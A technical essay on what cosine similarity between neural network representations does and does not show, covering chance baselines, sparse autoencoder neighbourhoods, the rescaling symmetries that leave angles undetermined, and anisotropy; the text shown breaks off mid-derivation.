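# What Cosine Similarity Between Learned Representations Shows

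## Cosine similarity, neighbourhoods and learned directions

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, a sentence or an image, into lists of numbers called vectors and computes its output from them. One can picture a vector as an arrow from the origin of a space with one dimension per entry, which means thousands of dimensions in current language models. The vectors at one layer all lie in the same space, called the layer's representation space. A single entry seldom means much on its own, so researchers who want to know what a network has learned compare whole vectors, usually by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

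Researchers mostly use cosine similarity to find a vector's neighbourhood. They pick a vector that seems to stand for some concept, compute its cosine with every other vector in a collection, and keep the k vectors with the highest values. For example, a vector that came from sentences about bridges might have neighbours with labels like "ferry" and "tunnel". Sometimes the network does represent ways of crossing water as one family, but the list isn't enough to show this, because it would have k entries whatever the network had learned.

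### Angle without length

For two vectors x and y, neither of them zero,

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The cosine similarity of x and y is x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖). The dot product x·y multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the length ‖x‖ is the square root of x·x. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the vectors. Doubling x, for example, doubles both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves the cosine unchanged.

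Suppose the vector a = (3, 4) has two candidates for its nearest neighbour, b = (8, 6) and c = (3, 0). The lengths of a, b and c are 5, 10 and 3. The dot product is 48 for a and b and 9 for a and c, so the cosines are 48/50 = 0.96 and 9/15 = 0.6. The nearest neighbour is therefore b by cosine but c by ordinary (Euclidean) distance, since c lies 4 units from a and b about 5.4. The raw dot product also ranks b first here, but that ranking depends on the vectors' lengths. Stretching c to (20, 0) raises its dot product with a to 60, ahead of b's 48, without changing any angle.

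The disagreement between cosine and distance disappears once every vector has length 1. For unit vectors,

$$\|x-y\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2\,(1-\cos(x,y))$$

so the cosine distance, 1 − cos, is exactly half the squared Euclidean distance. In the example a becomes (0.6, 0.8), b becomes (0.8, 0.6) and c becomes (1, 0). The squared distances from a are 0.08 and 0.80, twice 0.04 and twice 0.4. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, draws the practical consequence: on unit vectors the two measures rank all candidates identically and return the same k neighbours. Choosing the cosine over the distance therefore amounts to one decision, to throw the lengths away.

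### From document search to interpretability

Ignoring vector length made sense in document search. The mathematician Kisung You (2025), in *Semantics at an Angle*, traces the practice to SMART, a retrieval system of the 1970s that represented documents and queries as vectors of word counts. A document with twice as much text on the same subject has a vector that points the same way but is about twice as long, and this difference doesn't matter to someone searching for that subject. The same problem arises with words, because a frequent word has a longer count vector than a rare one even when the two are synonyms, as the survey *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) points out. The survey also cites Bullinaria and Levy (2007), who compared the cosine with five distance measures on four word-similarity tasks and found the cosine best overall.

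Around 2013, word2vec and then GloVe replaced vectors of counts with much shorter vectors that a model learns from text, and cosine remained the default way to compare them. Contrastive models such as CLIP, which matches images to captions, scale vectors to unit length before computing the training loss, so training adjusts the cosine directly. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a trained network, also use cosine. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted millions of directions from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and explored them by cosine neighbourhood. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used cosine both to match directions between training runs and to measure how crowded each direction is, as the mean cosine to its ten nearest neighbours.

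The original reason for dropping length does not automatically carry over to all these vectors. It has to be checked kind by kind.

### The vectors people compare, and what their lengths carry

A word embedding gives each word one fixed vector. In skip-gram with negative sampling, a common form of word2vec, each word has one vector as the central word and another as context. Training raises the dot product between a word and the contexts it occurs in, and lowers it for randomly drawn ones. The length of the resulting vector is related to how informative the word is, meaning how far the distribution of words around it departs from that of the whole corpus (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) found that a straight line relating this divergence to squared length accounted for 83% of the variance among words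 with more than 1,000 occurrences. "The" and "in" are among the least informative words by this measure because they can appear next to almost anything.

A word's frequency separately affects the length of its vector. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) isolates this effect with pseudowords, artificial words that share a real word's contexts but occur less often. The lengths of their vectors changed with frequency while their directions stayed constant. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) gives a natural example, the months of the year. More frequent months have longer vectors, except for "may", which is by far the most frequent but has the shortest vector because its many different contexts pull it in directions that partly cancel. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it discards information about frequency, which most users don't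 want, and about specificity, which they may want.

Contextual hidden states are the vectors that a language model computes at each layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. They depend on context, so "bank" has a different one in every sentence. Many interpretability researchers hold that concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. On that view, which Anthropic's interpretability team spelled out in a July 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, a stronger concept makes a longer contribution in the same direction. Oyama and colleagues extend their own result to the hidden states that feed the output layer. After centring and a linear transformation, the squared length of these states approximates how far the model's prediction at that position departs from its average prediction.

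Sentence embeddings condense a whole text into one vector, usually with an encoder that has learned to place matching texts close together. Some models return only vectors of length one, so cosine similarity has no differences in length to ignore. Kisung You reports that, as of April 2025, OpenAI's embedding models and two of Google's did this, while many other providers and open-source models did not.

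The output matrix of a language model has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state, plus a constant, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Doubling a row's length without changing its direction doubles the dot product for the same hidden state. Cosine similarity ignores length, so two rows can have a cosine of 1 and still give their tokens quite different probabilities.

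Researchers also construct vectors of their own. A "learned direction" here is any vector, constructed or found, that they take to represent a concept. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from the hidden states, such as whether a sentence is true. Its weight vector points in the direction in which the predicted probability rises, and the vector's length sets how steeply it rises. That length depends considerably on how strongly training penalised large weights. A difference-in-means direction needs no classifier. It is the average activation on examples with a concept minus the average on examples without it, and its length is the distance between the two averages. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it does not show whether the contrast is weak or strong. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies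 the method to passages. It subtracts the embedding of each human-written passage from that of its machine-written counterpart, averages the differences within each dataset, and compares the averages across datasets by cosine similarity. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states of a running model to change its behaviour, and many are differences in means. Its length sets the strength of the change. Half a steering vector and ten times the same vector have a cosine similarity of 1, but the first may have no visible effect while the second turns the output into gibberish.

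Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply most of the neighbour lists in recent interpretability work. An SAE is a second model that learns to rewrite a network's activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used,

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_i, \qquad f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{enc}}_i\cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

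where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each dictionary entry, called a feature or latent, thus has two vectors. The encoder vector determines when the feature is active and how strongly; the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. Doubling a decoder vector while halving its activation leaves the sum unchanged, so decoder length is a matter of convention. Templeton and colleagues multiply it into the activation, and Lim and colleagues hold it at 1 throughout training. Under either convention a cosine between decoder vectors discards nothing. Encoder length is different, since it affects how sharply a feature responds.

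A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them, so a feature's nearest neighbours can differ depending on which vectors are compared. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for using the decoder because encoder vectors work as gates and must lie at right angles to typical activations to keep most features inactive, a requirement that affects their angles but is unrelated to meaning. The argument is sensible, but decoder neighbourhoods group features by what they contribute to the network's activations, and the inputs that activate those features may have little in common.

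### What chance alone produces

If the vectors meant nothing and pointed in independent random directions, their cosines would average zero and typically be about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. To see why, let u and v be two such vectors, each of length 1. We can rotate the space until u lies along the first axis. Rotation changes no angle, and v is still equally likely to point anywhere, so the cosine is v₁, the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1 and no axis is special, so v₁² averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so v₁ averages zero. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does this calculation for 384 dimensions and gets 0.051, or about 2.9 degrees away from a right angle.

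In high dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is approximately normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the size of the embeddings in the *Relevance Supervision* study, the standard deviation is 0.036, and over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine similarity within ±0.108.

That is the right yardstick for two vectors chosen in advance. A nearest neighbour is the winner among n candidates, and winners score higher. The probability that one random candidate exceeds a cosine of t is roughly e^(−dt²/2), so among n candidates about n·e^(−dt²/2) will do so. Setting that number to 1 and solving for t gives the level that the best candidate should reach:

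$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

| Dimensions d | Typical random pair | Best of 16,384 | Best of 262,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 768 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 2,304 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The row for 2,304 dimensions fits Google's model Gemma 2 2B, which has public SAEs with roughly 16,000 or more latents. At that dimension, a cosine of 0.08 is nearly four standard deviations from the mean. That would be remarkable for a pair picked beforehand, but chance alone would produce it as the top entry of a neighbour list. Dictionary size has little effect because the threshold depends on n only through its logarithm, so sixteen times as many candidates raise it from 0.09 to 0.10.

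Finding the closest pair in a whole dictionary requires an even higher threshold, because the number of pairs grows as n². *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) derives the exact limiting distribution for this case. Its leading term is √(4 ln n / d), or 0.13 for 16,384 vectors in 2,304 dimensions. A smaller correction in the result shows that simple formulas of this kind give slightly high values; the best match to a single vector among 16,384 is nearer 0.08 than 0.09. Chance correlations can be much larger in low dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang calculate that with 50 vectors in 30 dimensions, a correlation of 0.615 can still be spurious.

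Cosines in real dictionaries are usually above the random level. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that in *Gemma Scope*, the public set of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, the cosines between decoder vectors and their nearest neighbours are well above that level. Lim and colleagues count two features from different training runs as the same if their cosine reaches 0.7. They tested this threshold by rotating one of the dictionaries at random, which keeps its internal angles but destroys any match with the other, and no rotated pair reached 0.7. Exceeding the random level is only a minimum requirement, because the formula for that level assumes directions are spread evenly through the space. Where vectors cluster on one side (anisotropy), even unrelated pairs can have cosines well above zero.

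### Three claims behind one list

People use a list of nearest neighbours to support three claims that need different evidence: that the vectors are close, that the concepts are related, and that the network processes them similarly.

One can judge how close two learned representations are by computing their cosine similarity and comparing it with the value expected by chance, given the number of candidates and dimensions.

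Concluding that two concepts are related in meaning because their vectors are similar also assumes that each vector represents the concept on its label. Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio near their Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is encouraging, but a person had to read the labels to see that they were related. Two words with a cosine of 0.6 could be synonyms, opposites, or words that merely appear in the same articles.

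To say that a model treats two directions alike is to make a claim about cause and effect. It means that they become active in similar circumstances, or that changing one has much the same consequences as changing the other. The angle between their decoder vectors cannot establish this. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that an SAE can learn a decoder vector in the geometrically correct place while the matching encoder almost never wins the competition to be active. The near-duplicates in *Gemma Scope* are an extreme case. Some of its dictionaries contain between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity above 0.97. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling* followed these up in one dictionary and found that every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never activated in over 250 million tokens.

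Features can also be strongly linked without being neighbours. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examines 38,125 cases in which switching features off (ablation) revealed a strong causal link between two features and a third that they help to produce. Both of the decoder cosines tested were below 0.4 in 62% of these cases. A cosine of 0.4 is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, so some of these features may still be closer than random vectors would be. But a researcher who kept only high-cosine pairs would have missed most of the strong links.

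## Whether training fixes the angles

Two copies of a network can give the same output for every input while their internal vectors lie at different angles. A function-preserving change of coordinates turns one copy into the other by transforming the vectors at one point in the network and undoing the transformation at a later point. If both copies also have the same training loss, training gives no reason to prefer one copy's cosine similarities over the other's, and a list of neighbours from either copy may be partly arbitrary. How much the angles can vary in this way depends on the training objective, the architecture and the layer the vectors come from.

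### A recommender with arbitrary cosines

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves the point for a simple recommender system. The data matrix X records which users consumed which items, with a row for each user and a column for each of p items. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have p rows and k columns. Row i of B is the embedding of item i. A user's embedding is the matching row of XA, which is the sum of the rows of A for the items the user consumed. The model scores each user-item pair by the dot product of their embeddings.

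There are two common ways to train such a model:

$$\text{(1)}\quad \min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|AB^\top\|_F^2$$

$$\text{(2)}\quad \min_{A,B}\ \|X-XAB^\top\|_F^2+\lambda\,\big(\|XA\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\big)$$

Here ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Objective 1 penalises the product ABᵀ, which is equivalent to randomly dropping some of the inputs during training. Objective 2 penalises the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately, much as weight decay penalises the weights of a deep network. Objective 1 tends to predict held-out data better than Objective 2.

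Objective 1 depends on A and B only through ABᵀ. Take any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, and replace A by AD and B by BD⁻¹. Then

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$$

so every score stays the same, and so does the loss. But the change stretches some coordinates of the item embeddings relative to others, which alters the angles between them.

Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the embedding (3, 1). The table shows what happens when we multiply the items' coordinates by a pair of numbers and the user's by their reciprocals.

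| Items multiplied by | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Scores | Item cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (1.5, 2) | 4 and 2 | 0.88 |
| (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | (6, 0.5) | 4 and 2 | −0.88 |

Multiplying the items by (s, t) gives a cosine of (s² − t²)/(s² + t²), which can take any value between −1 and 1. So the recommendations are compatible with items that are nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite.

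An even odder case arises when the model has full rank, meaning that it has as many dimensions as items (k = p). Write the singular value decomposition of the data as X = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σᵢ. The best product is then

$$AB^\top = V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right)V^\top$$

and objective 1 doesn't determine how to divide the diagonal matrix in the middle between A and B. If A takes all of it, then B = V. With k = p, V is a square orthogonal matrix, so its rows are at right angles to each other, and every pair of different items has a cosine of exactly zero. If B takes all of the diagonal matrix instead, the item cosines are in general not zero, though every prediction is the same. The first split works only because each item can have a direction to itself. In 50 dimensions, 1,000 items can't all be at right angles.

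To see what happens at lower rank, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items. They assigned the items at random to 5 clusters, drew each item's popularity from a power law, and had users pick items according to their cluster preferences. They then fitted rank-50 models with both objectives and plotted the item cosines next to the true clusters. Three reasonable splits of the diagonal matrix for objective 1 gave three very different plots, and objective 2 gave a fourth. They judged the plots by eye and didn't score how well each one recovered the clusters, so the simulation shows how widely the cosines vary but not which choice is best.

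One of their remedies is to compare the predictions instead of the embeddings, since the predictions, XABᵀ, are the same for every D. A second user at (3, −1) in the example would have scores of 2 and 4. The first item's scores would then be (4, 2) and the second's (2, 4), and the cosine between these two lists is 16/20 = 0.8 in all three rows of the table.

### A unique angle can still be a poor one

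Objective 2 removes the freedom because stretching one side now costs something. Let pᵢ be the sum of the squared i-th coordinates over all users, and qᵢ the same sum over all items. Multiplying the users' i-th coordinate by dᵢ and dividing the items' by dᵢ changes that coordinate's share of the penalty to

$$d_i^2\,p_i+\frac{q_i}{d_i^2}$$

which has a single minimum, where the two terms are equal. Rotating users and items together still costs nothing, but a rotation changes no angle.

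In the example with two users, the balanced solution puts the items at (√3, 1) and (√3, −1) and the users at the same two points. The scores are still 4, 2, 2 and 4, and the items' cosine is 0.5. That number is unique as long as we hold the scores fixed. In real training the penalty also shrinks the scores, by subtracting λ from each singular value of the score matrix. The singular values here are 6 and 2, so the item cosine becomes

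$$\frac{(6-\lambda)-(2-\lambda)}{(6-\lambda)+(2-\lambda)}=\frac{2}{4-\lambda}$$

for λ up to 2. A very weak penalty gives 0.5, λ = 1 gives 0.67 and λ = 2 gives 1. Each value is the only one that training can produce at that setting, yet nobody would say that the two items become more alike when an engineer changes λ. Steck and colleagues leave it open whether the unique solution of objective 2 gives the best similarities in practice.

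### Training on the unit sphere

Bouhsine wrote his defence of cosine similarity as a reply to this result. He accepts the mathematics but blames the problem on training a model with dot products and then measuring angles. He proposes keeping the embeddings at length 1 during training. One can rescale them after every training step, or compute the loss from the normalised vectors, as contrastive models do. Normalising only after training does not help, because it leaves every cosine in the table above unchanged.

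Proposition 8, the central claim of the reply, is false as stated. According to it, if all items have unit length, any diagonal rescaling other than the identity changes the length of at least one of them. Take the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and multiply their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5. They become (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has gone from 0 to 0.5.

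The error is in one step of the proof. If a rescaling multiplies the squared coordinates by cᵢ and keeps every item b at unit length, then

$$\sum_i (c_i-1)\,b_i^2=0$$

for every item. Bouhsine concludes that each item must be zero wherever cᵢ differs from 1. But some of the terms can be positive and others negative, and then they can cancel, as +0.25 and −0.25 do here. The claim does hold if the items' squared-coordinate vectors (b₁², …, b_k²) span the space, because then the only solution is cᵢ = 1 for every i. Both items in the counterexample have the squared-coordinate vector (½, ½), which spans only a line. A realistic collection has many more items than dimensions and will almost always meet the condition.

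That covers diagonal rescaling, but a general invertible matrix G can also keep every item at unit length while the users, whose lengths are free, undergo the inverse change. This requires bᵀ(GᵀG − I)b to be zero for every item b. In k dimensions, the symmetric matrix GᵀG − I has k(k + 1)/2 independent entries, so it takes at least that many items to rule out everything except rotations. In 50 dimensions that is 1,275 items, and the simulation above has only 1,000, so holding only the items to unit length would leave some of their angles free. This matters little for a model like CLIP, which normalises both images and captions and learns from hundreds of millions of pairs.

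With these repairs, training on the sphere is a good remedy for anyone who can choose the training objective. The meaning of a high cosine then depends on which pairs counted as matching in the training data. But most people with a list of neighbours from a language model didn't train the model. Bouhsine counts ordinary deep networks among the cases where the warning still applies, since batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay may each favour a different scaling at each layer.

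### Any invertible map

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, carries the argument from diagonal matrices to all invertible ones, and from recommenders to neural networks. Suppose that a layer produces the vector h and the next step computes Wh. For any invertible matrix D, replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged. The dot product of two vectors u and v, however, becomes

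$$(Du)^\top(Dv)=u^\top D^\top D\,v$$

D preserves all cosines only if DᵀD is a multiple of the identity, which makes D a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with a uniform change of scale. In the full-rank recommender, B is an invertible square matrix, and we can turn it into any other invertible matrix by adjusting A. The item cosines can therefore form any pattern that p linearly independent vectors can have.

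Cain inserted such maps into small trained networks, just before the final linear classifier, and adjusted the classifier to compensate. In a two-layer perceptron that recognises handwritten digits, the predictions didn't change, but the cosine between two hidden vectors moved by 0.133 on average. He also compared each vector's ten nearest neighbours before and after, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neighbours that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.72. In a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the cosines moved by only 0.050, but the Jaccard index was again 0.72.

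A Jaccard index of 0.72 means that about 16% of neighbours changed, not 28% as Cain reads it. Two lists of ten that share m entries have an index of m/(20 − m), so 0.72 gives m ≈ 8.4, or about 1.6 changed neighbours in ten. More uneven maps change more neighbours. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, the index fell to about 0.63, or 2.3 changed neighbours in ten, and the single nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the vectors.

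These experiments show what is possible, but not what training produces. Cain chose the maps himself, and he lists the networks' small size and the hand-made changes as limitations. Training may be unable to produce some of the modified networks. If h comes out of a ReLU, its entries are never negative, but Dh can have negative entries, so in general no setting of the original weights produces Dh. A ReLU layer by itself only allows reordering its units and scaling each one by its own positive factor.

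### What a transformer leaves free

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Most published neighbour lists for language models come from the residual stream. Training fixes its angles fairly well. The argument for this comes from *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a paper on compressing models by rotating their activations and then deleting the least important coordinates.

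Between the residual stream and each block of the network sits a normalisation step. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, apart from a constant. A rotation Q leaves lengths alone, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx)=\frac{Qx}{\|Qx\|}=Q\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}=Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

We can therefore rotate the token embeddings, let each block's input weights undo the rotation and its output weights reapply it, and let the final output matrix undo it at the end. The model still computes exactly the same function. This fails for a map D that is not a rotation. Undoing D after the normalisation gives x/‖Dx‖ instead of x/‖x‖, and the ratio of the two lengths differs from token to token. If D doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the error is a factor of 2 for some tokens and ½ for others, and no fixed set of weights can correct both. Normalisation thus largely restricts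 us to rotating the residual stream, which preserves every cosine. Engineers routinely use this freedom. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, rotates the activations to remove extreme values.

Many older models, including GPT-2, use LayerNorm instead, which first subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. Adding the same number to every entry of a residual vector therefore has no effect on the output, but it can greatly change the cosines. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) are at right angles, but adding 10 to every entry raises their cosine from 0 to 0.99. Subtracting each vector's own average before taking cosines removes this effect.

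Normalisation steps also contain learned scales, one for each coordinate. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for RMSNorm, the next weight matrix can absorb these scales without changing the function. The cosines between vectors taken just after the scales are therefore arbitrary, like those between the recommender's items. Cosines between rows of the output matrix are also arbitrary if the model doesn't reuse that matrix for its input embeddings, because the matrix can then absorb the scales of the last normalisation. Adding the same vector to every output row can also change these cosines without changing the probabilities, since every token's score shifts by the same amount.

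The angles between vectors inside the attention layers can change much more without affecting what the model computes. An attention head decides how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. Applying any invertible matrix Λ to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys leaves this dot product unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that cosines between keys, or between queries, are not properties of the function that the model computes. Many current models use rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. In these models, Λ can only rotate and scale each pair separately, but unequal scales can still change the cosines. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025)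 shows that a head's output weights can undo any invertible map on its value vectors, which carry the content that the head passes on, so the cosines between value vectors are not fixed either.

The table lists these cases and the hidden units of the gated feed-forward layers in Llama-style models. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives the rule for those units.

| Where the vectors come from | Changes that leave the output alone | Does the function fix the cosines? |
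|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotations | Yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Adding one number to all entries; rotations that keep the all-ones direction | Yes, after subtracting each vector's own average |
| Just after a normalisation's learned scales | Scaling each coordinate | No |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible map | No |
| Queries and keys, rotary positions | Rotating and scaling each pair of coordinates | No |
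| Values | Any invertible map | No |
| Hidden units of a gated feed-forward layer | Scaling each unit | No |

Whether training fixes the angles between a sparse autoencoder's decoder vectors depends on the activations it trains on. If an invertible map transforms the activations, applying the same map to the decoder vectors keeps all the features and their activations. But the autoencoder's loss measures the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, and Yao and colleagues point out that only rotations and reflections preserve this distance. In the residual stream, these are also the only such maps that leave the network's output unchanged, so this objection doesn't apply to decoder cosines there, though it does in the space of a head's keys or values.

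When activations are rescaled, a probe's weights must change in the opposite way to cancel the effect. Suppose that a difference-in-means direction and a probe's weight vector are both (1, 1). Doubling the first coordinate of the activations and halving the second turns the direction into (2, 0.5), and the probe must become (0.5, 2) to give the same predictions. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.47, although both still serve the same function. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine is therefore reasonable only where training leaves the activations free to rotate but not to change in other ways.

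This has practical consequences for methods that use cosines in the freer spaces. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two parameter settings of the same model, with identical outputs before any key is discarded, could lead it to discard different tokens. They propose measuring how much the attention scores would change on average if one key replaced another:

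$$d(k_1,k_2)^2=(k_1-k_2)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[qq^\top]\,(k_1-k_2)$$

The average runs over the queries q that actually occur. Any change we make to the keys comes with the inverse change to the queries, so the result stays the same.

### What weight decay and optimizers select

Training produces one set of weights, however many others would compute the same function. If it always produced the same set, the cosines would at least be reproducible.

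Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, pushes in that direction. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, study a loss L that depends on two matrices only through their product ABᵀ, as attention does with its query and key matrices. Adding the penalty (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) gives the attention version of Steck's second objective. Let G be the gradient of L with respect to the product. Wherever training comes to rest,

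$$GB+\lambda A=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad G^\top A+\lambda B=0$$

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and the second by Bᵀ gives the terms AᵀGB and BᵀGᵀA. These are transposes of each other, so AᵀA and BᵀB must be equal. This equality leaves only a shared rotation free, so the cosines between queries and those between keys are fixed.

Language models are rarely trained until their weights stop changing, and their usual optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay in a way that matches this theory only under simplifying assumptions. The evidence is still encouraging. In a small transformer trained with AdamW, the imbalance between AᵀA and BᵀB faded during training, and it faded faster with stronger decay. In Llama 2 7B, Kobayashi and colleagues compared each row of the query matrix with the matching row of the key matrix, for the first head in every layer, and found mostly equal lengths. This test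 is relevant because unequal stretching of single coordinates is what would distort the cosines. Kim found that eight public models needed scale corrections of only 0.837 to 1.077 to balance their paired matrices. This is weaker evidence because he measured one overall scale for each pair, and a uniform scale doesn't change the cosines within a head.

Some selection happens even without weight decay. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, recalls a known result about gradient descent with very small steps: it keeps the difference AᵀA − BᵀB at its starting value. A model that starts with weights near zero therefore stays nearly balanced. But balance isn't the same as good sense. Under Steck's first objective, the balanced solution has A = B and

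$$BB^\top=V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\lambda/\sigma_i^2}\right)V^\top$$

With full rank and a weak penalty, this is close to the identity matrix. Gradient descent would then reach a solution close to the one in which no item resembles any other.

With Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, the result of training also depends on the starting coordinates. If we rotate the hidden coordinates shared by A and B before training, gradient descent follows the same path, rotated, and arrives at the same product. So does Muon, a newer optimizer, apart from rounding errors. Adam doesn't, because it scales its step separately for each coordinate. Singh trained pairs of transformers that began as the same function and differed only by a rotation within each attention head. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56% of their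 size. He didn't measure cosines, but models that differ this much in which tokens attend to which are unlikely to have the same angles between their keys.

Compression can undo the angles that training selected. Kim points out that some quantization methods equalise the weights of adjacent layers, or move scale from the activations into the next weight matrix. Both steps preserve the function the model computes but rescale coordinates unevenly, so the cosines there needn't match those in the original model. Methods that use rotations, such as *QuaRot*, don't have this effect on the residual stream.

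Training a model again is the direct way to find out what training selects. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, trained recommenders ten times on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They compared each item's ten nearest neighbours by cosine across the runs. On five datasets, the average Jaccard index was between 0.45 and 0.73 for a method called BPR-MF, and between 0.32 and 0.62 for another, P-MF. At 0.32, about half of the ten neighbours changed. Popular items kept many more of their neighbours than rare ones did.

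Both methods penalise users and items separately, so arbitrary rescaling probably does not explain why the neighbourhoods changed between runs. Gabbolini and colleagues point instead to rare items, which receive so few updates that their starting values still influence their final ones. The recommendations also changed, so the runs produced different models rather than one model in different coordinates. Proving that a layer allows only rotations therefore does not show that its neighbourhoods will stay the same after retraining.

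One can object that the angles in a single trained model are facts about that model, even if other weights would have done the same job. Yao and colleagues agree, but they say that any broader claim requires evidence that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs.

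## What counts as a high cosine

Random directions in 768 dimensions nearly always have cosines within about 0.1 of zero, but in many language models the average cosine between unrelated hidden states is 0.5 or more, and in a few layers it exceeds 0.9. Whether a cosine of 0.9 is high therefore depends on the representation space, and it means little without the cosines of unrelated pairs from the same space for comparison.

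### Measuring anisotropy

A set of vectors is anisotropic if it covers some directions more densely than others. The usual measure is the mean cosine of random pairs, which one can compute without drawing any pairs. Scale the n vectors to length 1 and add them up to get a vector s. The mean cosine over all pairs is then

$$\frac{\|s\|^2-n}{n(n-1)}$$

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) points out that, for a large set of vectors, the average cosine between pairs is almost exactly the squared length of the average unit vector. It measures how strongly the vectors point in a shared direction.

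Another measure is the share of variance in the top few directions. For the first direction, one subtracts the mean from every vector, finds the direction along which they vary most (the first principal component), and divides the variance along it by the total variance. If 768-dimensional vectors varied equally in every direction, this share would be 0.13%.

Mean cosine and the share of variance in the top direction can give opposite results. If half the vectors are (1, 0) and half are (−1, 0), the mean cosine is about zero, but all the variance lies in one direction. Vectors scattered evenly around a point far from the origin have a high mean cosine and no dominant direction. Some papers don't subtract the mean first, so the mean itself counts as a direction. In Liu and Shu's data, Reddit comments embedded with the language model DeBERTa, the top direction holds 32% of the variance with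 the mean subtracted, but 92.5% of the total squared length without subtracting it.

### A shared offset and a rogue dimension

Suppose that every vector is the sum of a shared mean, with squared length 9, and an individual part, with squared length 1, at right angles to the mean. If the individual parts of x and y have cosine c, then

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{9+c}{9+1}=0.9+0.1\,c$$

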